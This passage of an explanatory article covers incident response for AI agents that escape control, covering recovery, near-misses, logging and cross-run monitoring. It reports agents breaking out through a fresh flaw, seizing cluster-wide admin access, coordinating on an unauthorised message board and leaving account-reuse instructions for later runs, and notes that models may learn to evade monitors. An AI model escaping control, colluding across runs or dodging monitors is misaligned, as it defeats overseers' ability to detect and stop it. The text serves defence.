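Before restarting, operators should test their monitors and shutdown mechanisms, as described earlier, rebuild from versions they have verified, and show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. They might show this last point by replaying what the agent did. The shop, for example, would send Monday's email and Thursday's complaint through the repaired system with a dummy payment service. A replay is a minimum, since it tests only the route the agent took last time. In July, OpenAI's agents got out again through a different flaw from the one the company had just fixed.

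For incidents during training, the agencies also require that recovery not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Ordinary security has no equivalent requirement. If a laboratory simply penalised every run its monitor flagged, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

The practices also define a near-miss, an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Operators that record near-misses can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The agencies ask organisations to share such reports voluntarily, and to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that future phases of the work may address agentic AI more broadly.

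### Speed, volume and agents that act together

Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face in July, but the payment service in the earlier example would pay out €30,000 in that time. When an agent can do harm that quickly, automatic limits have to contain it, and people can only review it afterwards.

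Reading the record takes even longer. According to the security company NeuralTrust, AISI's staff had to review more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs, or about 1,700 per run. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse over 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

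Storing everything is expensive, and Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies match the detail of their logs to the risk of each agent. They cite network engineers, who record perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating traffic, but a shop that logged one refund in a thousand would almost certainly miss the refund it needed to investigate. The shop should log every payment, refusal and memory write in full, and could sample routine lookups.

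Full logs are also a privacy risk, since they contain customers' emails and addresses and sometimes passwords. An erased note can also survive in a log of what the agent read, which would undo the deletions described earlier. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' calls for preservation with their own privacy duties before an incident. The shop might keep identifiers, amounts and decisions for a year but the text of emails for only 90 days, in separate storage that few employees can open. An investigator five months later could then establish that note 77 led to the refund, but not what Monday's email said.

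Activity may be hardest to notice when it is spread across agents that each look harmless. One of the first messages on OpenAI's unauthorised message board asked whether anyone had a missing file. A reviewer reading that run alone would have seen only an agent asking for help. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs followed them. A monitor that treated each run separately would have missed the connection.

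Monitors therefore need to compare runs, looking for agents that use the same account, file or credential without a reason to share it. The shop has a simpler version of this problem. If ten refund agents each issue nine refunds an hour, none of them triggers the alert, which is set at eleven, but together they issue 90 when 40 would be normal. An alert on the combined total would catch this. The payment service is the natural place for it because every refund passes through that service.
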